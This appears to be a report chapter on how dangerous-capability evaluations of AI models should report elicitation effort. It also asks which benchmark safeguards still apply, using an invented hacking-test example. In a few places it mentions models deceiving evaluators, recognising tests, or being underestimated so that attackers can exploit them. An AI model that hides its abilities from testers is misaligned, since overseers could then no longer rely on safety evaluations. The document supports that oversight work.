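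## How elicitation effort should be reported

Most people who rely on a dangerous-capability evaluation can't repeat it. They lack the helpful-only model, the test tasks and often the money, so they depend on the developer's account. If that account gives only a low score, they can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers stopped too soon.

### A vague result and a complete one

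Here is an invented example, in which all the figures are made up. Suppose a system card contains this result:

> The model succeeded in 30% of attempts at our hacking exercises. Our threshold is 50%, so the model does not pose a serious cyber risk.

A complete entry for the same invented test might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A small criminal group with paid access to the model |
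| Model | Final release candidate, in a helpful-only version; 2 of 300 attempts ended in refusals, which the testers reran |
| Exercises | 30, none of which the testers had used to develop prompts or scaffolds |
| Tools and prompts | Command line, Python, debugger and offline manuals, but no internet; an outside reviewer has the full prompts |
| Limits per attempt | 10 million tokens, 500 turns, 8 hours |
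| Attempts | 10 at each exercise, 300 in all |
| Result | 90 successes, or 30% (95% range: 16% to 44%); at least one success on 15 of the 30 exercises |
| Result at smaller budgets | 12% at 1 million tokens, 24% at 5 million |
| Fine-tuning | Only to remove refusals |
| Staff time | Two engineers for three weeks, or 240 hours |
| Causes of the 210 failures | 120 ran out of tokens, 60 chose the wrong attack, 30 gave up early |
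| Tried without success | A planning prompt and a second model that checked each step; each added less than two points on practice exercises |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning on solved exercises; larger token budgets |
| Safety margin | 10 points, chosen before the test |

The complete entry undermines the developer's conclusion. More than half of the failed attempts ran out of tokens, and the last doubling of the budget added six points. If the score kept rising by six points per doubling, the model would use up the 10-point margin and reach 50% at about 100 million tokens, about three times the testers' budget. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average with a 50-million-token cap, so a criminal group could easily afford that many. An attacker who can keep trying may not need the larger budget, since the model solved half of the exercises at least once in ten attempts.

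The agent gave up early in 30 attempts. These look like spurious failures, because an extra line in the prompt might have kept it going. Fixing them could raise the score to as much as 40%.

The same 30% would have been reassuring if the score had stopped rising at 5 million tokens and most failures had come from a misunderstanding that persisted after fine-tuning on solved exercises, because readers would then have had good reason to think the model was near its limit. The failed ideas also show which explanations the testers have already checked. Staff time lets readers compare the testers' effort with that of the attacker, who might work on the problem for much longer than 240 hours.

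*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) asks evaluators to name the company hosting the model, because companies may run the same model in compressed form or limit how much text it can read at once, which can make it noticeably less capable. It also asks them to state the reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers) and whether safeguards were on, and to report any sign in the transcripts that the model recognised the test.

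### Proposed standards

Several groups have proposed what evaluators should record. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines include a section on reports, and AISI wrote a checklist for its own researchers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before setting out *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for AI evaluations of any kind. NIST's draft guidance covers benchmark tests of both models and agents, and NAAIMES built on it in July 2026.

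| Proposal | What evaluators record about elicitation | How others can check it | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Why each unsuccessful run failed, and any warning signs | Another team tries to beat the result | Example guidelines, 2024 |
| AISI | Baseline, pilot study, positive and negative results | Colleagues use the same formats and shared documents | Checklist in use at AISI |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques, number of runs | Readers grade the report; an outside body vouches for secret details | Version 1, 2025 |
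| Carro and colleagues (PREP-Eval) | The plan, and every departure from it | Readers compare the report with a time-stamped plan | Version 1.0, 2025 |
| NIST | Settings of the test protocol | Evaluators share details and, ideally, transcripts | Initial draft, January 2026 |
| NAAIMES | Every change to prompts and settings, its effect, and the settings discarded | Evaluators keep full logs | July 2026 |

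METR's is the only proposal in the table that asks evaluators to take a position on the elicitation gap, by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Either declaration can turn out to be wrong. METR suggests having another team try to improve the score, and later comparing the performance people actually achieve with what the evaluators projected. The testers in the invented example couldn't honestly make the first declaration, because their own results suggested that a larger budget would help.

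STREAM is the most useful of these for someone reading a system card. It covers elicitation details, which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and how the model performed under alternative test conditions. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer that honestly describes a poor scaffold and a tiny budget could get a good grade, although readers would at least know that a low score from the model was weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

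Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, is harder to apply to elicitation because testers can't list in advance the prompts that will work. But they can commit beforehand to the test exercises, the threshold, the safety margin and a minimum amount of staff time. Carro and colleagues allow changes to the plan as long as the final report explains them.

NIST asked for comments on its draft of AI 800-2 by March 31, 2026, and NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July. The draft, which The Box Commons discusses in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), already covers scaffolds, stopping conditions, and limits on tokens, time and cost. It treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University wanted it to go further, because they consider transcripts essential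 for judging whether an agent is safe, since the final score doesn't show what the agent did along the way.

The NAAIMES guide is the most explicit about unsuccessful experiments, but it doesn't cover tests of agents, which include most of the serious hacking exercises. For agent tests, it refers readers to METR and NIST, among others. AISI's researchers also record failed experiments, mainly so that their colleagues don't repeat them.

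### What developers have promised and must report

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a legal duty on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendix, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Elicitation must also match what likely attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

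The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* limits this duty in two ways. The duty applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must carry out before putting a model on the market, but the lighter tests in between need not meet the same standard. Developers also report to the European Commission's AI Office under confidentiality rules, so the AI Office may learn about a weak scaffold that the public never hears of.

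The code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2, 2026, by demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law's effect on elicitation therefore depends on what each company has promised and how specific those promises are.

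METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes twelve companies' policies side by side. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI aimed to approximate everything its assumed attacker could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind aimed to give its models suitable scaffolding so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. OpenAI's aim is more demanding because it gives outsiders a standard for judging the test, namely what the attacker could achieve.

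Promises about what to publish are weaker. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 pledge to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic's pledge to publish key information without sensitive details. Neither pledge mentions elicitation.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic released a substantially different version in February 2026. The current one, version 3.4 of July 8, 2026, has the company write risk reports and sets rules for redactions and outside review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects most of the company's board, has been able to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. An outside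 reviewer who sees the unredacted material could check the elicitation in a way the public can't.

### What audits have found

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes testing.

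These scores measure companies' written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it has written down, that scoring involves judgment, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 individual scores, which makes them easier to dispute. The strongest finding is probably that many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its commitments.

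The Future of Life Institute reviewed what eight companies had reported about elicitation for their recent models and found nothing from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported their methods, but unevenly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompting without specifying which tests used each. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at its hacking exercises and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50, which makes their scores hard to compare.

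In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed and two co-authors used STREAM to examine three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but none thoroughly listed its elicitation conditions. The results are weak evidence of typical practice because these three reports were better than most.

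A survey in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. Readers need both, since attackers may get around safeguards that stop an ordinary user.

Some company results from this period changed a great deal when someone tested the model or calculated the score differently. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Companies also published results without saying what score would indicate danger, as OpenAI did when it reported that Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional hacking exercises. These cases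 came from critics looking for bad examples, so they show how far a published score can mislead but not how often.

The academic literature has a similar problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the models tested with the best model available at the time of testing, using an index of general ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.9 points below the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5.

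That figure depends heavily on estimated dates, because most papers don't give their test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates may be more likely to use recent models.

The findings on disclosure don't depend on these estimates. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test. Among full papers about models with a reasoning setting, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker could easily read such an abstract as evidence that current models can't do something, even if the researchers had tested an older model with its reasoning switched off.

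Gringras and Salahshoor also show how modest weaknesses might add up. If nine choices about the model and its set-up each preserved 90% of its ability, and the losses were independent, only 39% would remain. The losses are unlikely to be independent in practice, since a better scaffold can compensate for a weaker prompt, but the calculation is a good argument for reporting every choice. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for doing so.

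### Reporting computation at the time of use

Noam Brown, an AI researcher, argued in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. Performance depends increasingly on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that evaluators plot performance against test-time compute and that developers update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

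Under the proposal, a framework would have to define a threshold by what a model can do at a given cost, such as breaking into a certain kind of network for $100, $10,000 or $1 million, rather than by whether the model can do it at all. In the invented example, the developer would publish the curve up to 10 million tokens and then have to explain why it stopped there.

Goemans (2026) gives a broader reason for the change. Rules that focus on the model are based on the assumption that its abilities depend mainly on the computation and data used in training. They work less well when more progress comes from extra computation during use and better scaffolds.

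EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24, roughly a third as many, and still matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The paper suggests adding technical annexes to the code of practice that would require developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call, and to run their dangerous-capability evaluations at that budget.

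One agent task can involve hundreds of calls, so the declared budget would have to cover the whole task, not just each call. A declared budget also can't bind anyone who downloads a model's weights, so for those models Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the documentation instead.

The code's introductory principles already call on developers to consider the computing resources foreseeably available when people use a model, and an increase in those resources can trigger new tests. Brown's proposal would turn that principle into numbers that readers could check. Developers would still have to judge how much computation is realistic, but readers who expect a richer attacker could look further along the published curve.

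### Recipes, cost and comparability

The most serious objection to full disclosure is that it could help attackers. If a particular prompt or scaffold doubles a model's success rate at hacking, publishing it would give everyone the same advantage. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body.

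The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would limit public reporting further. The forum, an industry body, would publish main findings and study limitations, share detailed methods only within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific weaknesses privately. Even general descriptions of how testers enhanced the model would normally stay within the trusted networks.

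That seems too restrictive for much of what readers need. The number of tokens, attempts and staff hours in the invented entry would not show an attacker how to carry out an attack, and neither would the fact that most runs ended too early. The exact prompts, fine-tuning data and working exploits could, which is a good reason to withhold them. A few harmless-looking numbers, such as a very low cost per successful attack, could still attract attackers, so a developer may sometimes have good reason to withhold those too.

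The value of a confidential review depends on the reviewer's access and independence. A statement that an expert "reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a summary for an hour. It should specify what the reviewer saw, how much time they had and whether they could run the model themselves. The code of practice requires outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Some evaluators protect their independence by publishing their own reports, as SecureBio has done for models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

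Cost is a weaker objection, since evaluation software can record most of the settings automatically and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Finding out why runs failed takes the most work. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the 210 failures in the invented example would take 35 hours, or about 15% of the time the engineers had already spent. NAAIMES suggests using language models to scan transcripts when there are too many to read, and comparing a sample of their judgments with people's. It does not specify what evaluators with little money should do first. For a hazard test, finding the causes of failure seems a better use of that money than making the score more precise, since the causes can change the conclusion.

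One concern is that scores stop being comparable if every developer uses its own scaffold and budget. According to NAAIMES, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. A developer can run each model once in a standard set-up and once with the best elicitation it can manage, then report both scores. The first score is for comparing models, and the second is for checking against a safety threshold.

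## Which safeguards of the language-benchmark period still apply

After GLUE scores rose too easily, researchers proposed remedies including hidden questions, harder questions, checks for shortcuts and better comparisons with people. Most of these lower a score or stop it from rising for the wrong reason. Testers who worry that a score understates what a model can do need to know whether a remedy would also lower a correct score.

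### Secret questions and contamination checks

Benchmark organisers keep some questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published 2,500 expert questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and held back others. A model that had only memorised the public questions would do noticeably worse on the private ones. Hazard testers have the same reason to keep questions private, since a memorised answer makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

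Keeping test questions secret also hides mistakes. If an answer key is wrong, a capable model loses points, and outsiders can't notice the error because they have never seen the question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that organisations disclose who wrote the questions, whether anyone tested for contamination and when they last updated the set, though the questions may stay private. A hazard test also needs an outside reviewer who can read the questions, because none of those disclosures would reveal a wrong key.

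Contamination checks are still necessary, but testers shouldn't automatically discard every suspect task. Suppose 16 of 40 hacking tasks are suspect because they use publicised flaws. The model solves 12 of those and 6 of the other 24, so it scores 45% on the whole set and 25% without the suspect tasks. If the threshold is 40%, the model crosses it only if the suspect tasks are kept. As with GPT-6 Astra's exploit scores, the model could have done better on the suspect tasks because it memorised solutions or because those flaws are easier to exploit.

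Testers can find out by altering the suspect tasks so that the published solutions no longer work, for example by changing the layout of the vulnerable program. If the model still solves 11 of the 16, it scores 43% and has shown a real ability. Testers who can't alter the tasks should report both scores and compare the higher one with the threshold until they know more.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

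Once models had passed the human baselines, some researchers kept benchmarks difficult by selecting questions that models failed. In adversarial filtering, researchers remove the questions that a chosen model answers easily from a large pool. In adversarial collection, people write new questions that they hope the model will get wrong.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website for adversarial data collection, where contributors write examples meant to fool a model. A contributor sees the model's answer at once and tries again if it was right. Other people check the examples that fooled the model, and developers can then train a stronger model on the results and start another round. On one natural language inference dataset collected in such rounds, models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not exceed 50% in the second and third rounds. MLCommons,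 an engineering consortium, later formed a group to develop the platform.

Having people write examples to fool the models corrected a problem, since easy questions full of clues had made weak models look strong. But Kiela and colleagues also used the results to judge how good the models were. Across their first four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples fooled the model, and they concluded that language processing was "far from solved". Because the contributors were trying to fool the models, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail on ordinary text.

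Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made the main objection to building tests from questions that current models fail. They agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken, but argued that such questions don't necessarily make a good test. Filtering out the questions a chosen model can answer may remove whole skills that the task requires. It also rewards models for being different, since a new model can score well despite making mistakes on the kinds of questions the old one got right, which are no longer in the test.

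In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered benchmark questions with an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and discards those that most of the classifiers answer correctly. Most of the 18 models they tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After they filtered the set with their strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

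Filtering the questions did not change what the models could do. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model did especially badly when the filter used the same base model. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. Bowman notes that someone could build an adversarial set on which a careful person would score zero, by collecting only the questions where that person disagreed with the majority.

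Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, 50 of the answers are wrong, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the model failed, and nearly all of the 50 with wrong answers, because the model's correct answers don't match the key. About 21% of the remaining questions have a wrong answer, up from 5%. Expert review can remove many of them if it is thorough.

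*Humanity's Last Exam* used this kind of filter. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that stumped the models went on to expert review. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, were low "partially by design". *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answers. A model that made no mistakes in physics would score only about 84% on those questions. The filter may not be the only cause, but it would let this kind of error through.

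Removing the tasks that a current model solves makes a hazard test understate what models can do. Suppose testers collect 100 hacking tasks, of which the current model solves 60, and keep only the 40 it fails. The model now scores zero. A successor that solves those 60 and ten more scores 25% on the filtered set, although it can do 70% of the original tasks. If the danger threshold is 50%, the filtered score wrongly classes the successor as safe, even though an attacker could use it for the easier tasks that the testers removed.

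Developers still build tests this way. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, accepts a question only if at most three of five chosen models answer it correctly. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) discards any category of medical task in which every tested agent passes every task. Both rules leave room to measure progress, which makes sense for comparing strong models. Developers of a hazard test can include very hard tasks for the same reason, but they should keep the easier ones and never compare a score on a filtered set with a threshold.

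Adversarial collection could be more useful in reverse, with testers rewarding contributors for finding dangerous tasks that the model completes. Expert teams already look for such tasks when they probe a model by hand. The success rate on these tasks would be inflated, but each genuine success would prove that the model can do the task.

### Leaving out part of the question

Gururangan's team found the clues in natural language inference by hiding the premise. In a partial-input baseline like this one, researchers remove something a person would need to answer the question and check whether a program still beats chance. It is one of the few remedies that hazard testers can adopt almost unchanged.

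*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one such safeguard, testing models on the answers without the questions, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biological knowledge that could have harmful uses. Guessing among the four answers scores 25%, and always choosing the longest scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the answers scored between 50% and 55%. All three were correct on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. The team removed those 405 to make a stricter version. A small model it had trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

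Some developers still use the original set. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a coding model scored 78.1%, against 83% to 86% for three comparison models, and concludes that the coding model is no more knowledgeable than similar open models. Shortcuts probably raised all four scores, so part of the gap may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

However, removing every question that a model can answer from the answer choices alone could remove too much. One of the 405 questions asks what an influenza virus's copying enzyme does. The three wrong answers are false statements about the virus, so a model that knows some virology can choose the right one without seeing the question. Its success is partly evidence of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Testers should report scores both with and without these questions.

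The check has two limits. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline proves that a clue exists, but not that a particular model uses it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a test can pass the check and still contain a clue. Its experiment hid one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination revealed the answer. A program given only one of the sentences could do no better than chance, while one given both could score 100%.

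The equivalent check for agents is to run one that does nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable flight. The correct response leaves the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Hazard testers can run the same check with an agent that has no tools or only guesses.

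### Tasks the model should pass

Testers can catch a score that is too high by running a do-nothing agent, but to catch one that is too low, they need a task they already know the model can do. Medical laboratories call this a positive control. They run a sample known to contain the virus, and if the test comes back negative, they know the test is faulty.

Suppose a model solves 90% of beginners' hacking exercises in a scaffold that works well. Testers add ten similar exercises to a new hazard test, and the model solves only four. Chance alone would produce a score that low about once in 7,000 tests, so the new set-up is almost certainly at fault. Until the testers fix it, they can't conclude anything from the model's failures on the test's harder tasks.

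Testers can run a known correct solution through the scorer to check whether it is rejected. They can also give the agent the first steps of an attack and see whether it can finish the remaining easy steps. If it can't, the problem may be in the tools or the prompt.

O'Brien's team ran a similar check on its own low scores. Models it had trained on data without hazardous biology did badly on WMDP-Bio. The filtering might also have removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the models less used to the format. To test this, the team trained models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology filtered out. Scores on the stricter question set rose by only about two points, whether or not the original training data had been filtered, and the filtered model stayed well behind. The team concluded that its low score most likely reflected a real lack of knowledge.

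Passing a control doesn't prove that the testers elicited everything the model can do. A scaffold may work well on a ten-minute exercise but lose track of a ten-hour attack. The controls therefore need to resemble the dangerous task in length and required tools, as far as testers can find such tasks that the model is able to do.

### The same set-up for every model

Benchmark organisers tried to test every model under the same conditions so that a higher score would mean a better model. Bowman and Dahl warn that without a trustworthy shared measure, specialists can choose settings that hide a lack of progress. Using the same conditions for every model removes much of that freedom, but a model can perform far below its best under them.

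Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depended on the scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with a rival, assuming the rival was also tested in the standard scaffold. But anyone deciding whether Astra could do something dangerous needs to know about the 99.9% if an attacker could use or build a similar scaffold. Running OpenAI's scaffold on new puzzles would show how much of the 37-point gain is overfitting.

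In a hazard test, it makes more sense to give each model equal effort than an identical set-up. Testers might give two engineers three weeks to improve each model's score, with the same budget for running each model. An unfamiliar model can still be at a disadvantage because the engineers will know fewer of its quirks, so three weeks should be a minimum. If the score is still rising after that, the testers should continue, however long they worked on the last model.

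### One attempt and a fixed answer format

Scoring only one attempt at each question takes little compute and prevents a developer from picking the luckiest of many. *HealthAgentBench* still scores one attempt at each of its 75 tasks. But if an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 70% chance of recording a failure.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores depend on the way successes are counted, even for very easy questions. It groups questions that people find simple into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in a family's four tries was enough, but averaged only 85.8% when all four had to succeed.

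The relative difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is far larger for hard tasks. If a model has a 10% chance on each independent attempt, it has a 34% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but only a 0.01% chance of four successes. A company that wants a reliable assistant needs consistent success, while an attacker who can retry may need only one. Hazard testers should therefore make several attempts at each task and state whether the attacker they have in mind needs one success or consistent success.

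Strict answer formats had a similar purpose. A program that looks for an exact word or pattern grades every model by the same rule, and an answer's persuasiveness doesn't affect the grade. It can also reject a correct answer. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, describes a sound refusal that failed because its wording didn't match the grader's pattern, and a correct diagnosis that failed because it lacked the expected headings. The final scores showed neither problem, and finding them required reading the transcripts.

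Reading a small sample of rejected answers can show how much grading errors lower a score. Suppose a model makes 300 attempts and the grader accepts 100, for a score of 33%. The testers read 50 of the 200 rejected answers and find that five were correct. If that rate holds for the rest, the grader rejected about 20 correct answers and the score should be about 40%. The testers should then repair the grader and rescore all 300 attempts.

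Testers can instead have a language model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, a method that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists alongside fixed patterns. The model may accept wrong answers, so testers need to check a sample of the accepted answers as well. Exact matching is still best where the format is part of the task. For example, an exploit with one wrong byte may do nothing, and the scorer should reject it.

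### Practice tasks and test tasks

Machine-learning researchers learned long ago not to tune a system on the data they will use to evaluate it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities follow the same rule when they keep their practice tasks separate from the test tasks.

Reserving tasks for practice makes scores less precise when tasks are scarce. If a team has 60 tasks and reserves half, the margin of error on a score of 50% grows from about 13 percentage points to 18. Bowman and Dahl wanted benchmarks large enough to detect tiny improvements between good models, which can take hundreds of thousands of examples. A hazard test doesn't need that precision if the score is far from the threshold, but near it, 30 tasks may be too few to tell whether the model has crossed it.

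A strict ban on tuning can also lead testers to underestimate what some attackers could do. A criminal trying to break into a particular piece of software can install a copy, run the agent against it for a week and rewrite the prompt after every failure. For that attacker, adjusting the agent to the target is part of the attack. Testers can imitate this by letting the agent improve on each test task, as Wei's team did with a fixed eight-hour budget. The agent should learn only from what the attacker could observe, such as whether the program crashed, and never from the answer key. The resources used for the adjustment also have to count towards the attacker's budget.

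### Human baselines

GLUE's human score came from crowd workers with brief instructions. If they had been hurried or poorly paid, they would probably have scored even lower, and models would have reached "human level" sooner. A weak human baseline inflated claims of progress, and the remedy was to find better-trained people and give them more reason to try.

Bowman and Dahl explain how even careful people can score lower than a model on a benchmark. They cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are ambiguous. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on those examples, and the benchmark counts the majority's view as correct. Someone who makes no mistakes elsewhere and honestly reports their judgement on the ambiguous examples will score 92% on average. A model that has learned which way majorities lean could score 100% without understanding the examples any better.

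In a hazard test, the human score often helps set the threshold, so a weak baseline leads to a false alarm. If bored volunteers do badly on a laboratory quiz, a mediocre model will seem to outperform biologists. The result depends on which humans set the baseline. In the HANS experiment, a model scoring 85% would have beaten the crowd workers but not the linguists. A baseline can now also be too strong, because a model that scores below leading virologists on a biology test may still know far more than anyone an attacker could recruit. The right comparison is with the level of skill that would make the attacker dangerous.

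Low effort by participants can also hide a danger in studies that measure how much a model helps people. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with only the internet and 30% would succeed with AI if they worked hard, a threefold uplift. If the AI group consists of unpaid volunteers and half give up early, only 15% succeed and the measured uplift falls to 1.5. If people in both groups give up at the same rate, the ratio stays at three, but with fewer successes the study may be unable to distinguish the effect from chance. Testers can reduce this problem by paying for results and training people to use the model well.

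Human baselines also show whether a task is possible, which mattered less when the problem was scores that were too high. Testers know a task is possible if a skilled person can complete it with the same tools and rules as the agent. If nobody has completed it, a model's failure may only mean that the task is broken. Most Dynabench tasks reported no human performance, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, and a hazard test with the same omission would be hard to interpret.

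For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement. Testers should also report how much they paid participants and how long participants worked, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low human score reflects a hard task or little effort.

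### Verdicts

| Remedy | Error it corrected | Effect when the feared error is a low score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test sets | Training on the answers | Can hide broken questions and wrong keys | Keep, with an outside reviewer |
| Contamination checks | Credit for memorised answers | Discarding every suspect task can hide a real ability | Keep, but alter and rerun suspect tasks |
| Selecting questions that models fail | Easy questions that flattered weak models | Lowers scores by design | Drop for thresholds; use only as extra hard tasks |
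| Partial-input checks | Credit for clues unrelated to the skill | Still exposes false successes but misses false failures | Keep, and add tasks the model should pass |
| Identical set-ups | Gains that came from favourable settings | Leaves some models far below their best | Keep for ranking; use the best set-up for thresholds |
| Single attempts | Picking the luckiest result | Misses abilities that work only some of the time | Change to repeated attempts that match the attacker |
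| Strict answer formats | Lenient or inconsistent grading | Rejects correct answers in the wrong form | Change, and read samples of rejected and accepted answers |
| No tuning on the test | Fixes that work only on the test questions | Understates attackers who can practise on their target | Keep separate practice tasks; allow tuning the attacker could do |
| Human baselines | Misjudging how good a score is | Experts who are too strong, or AI users who don't try, make a model look safe | Change to match the attacker, and pay for real effort |
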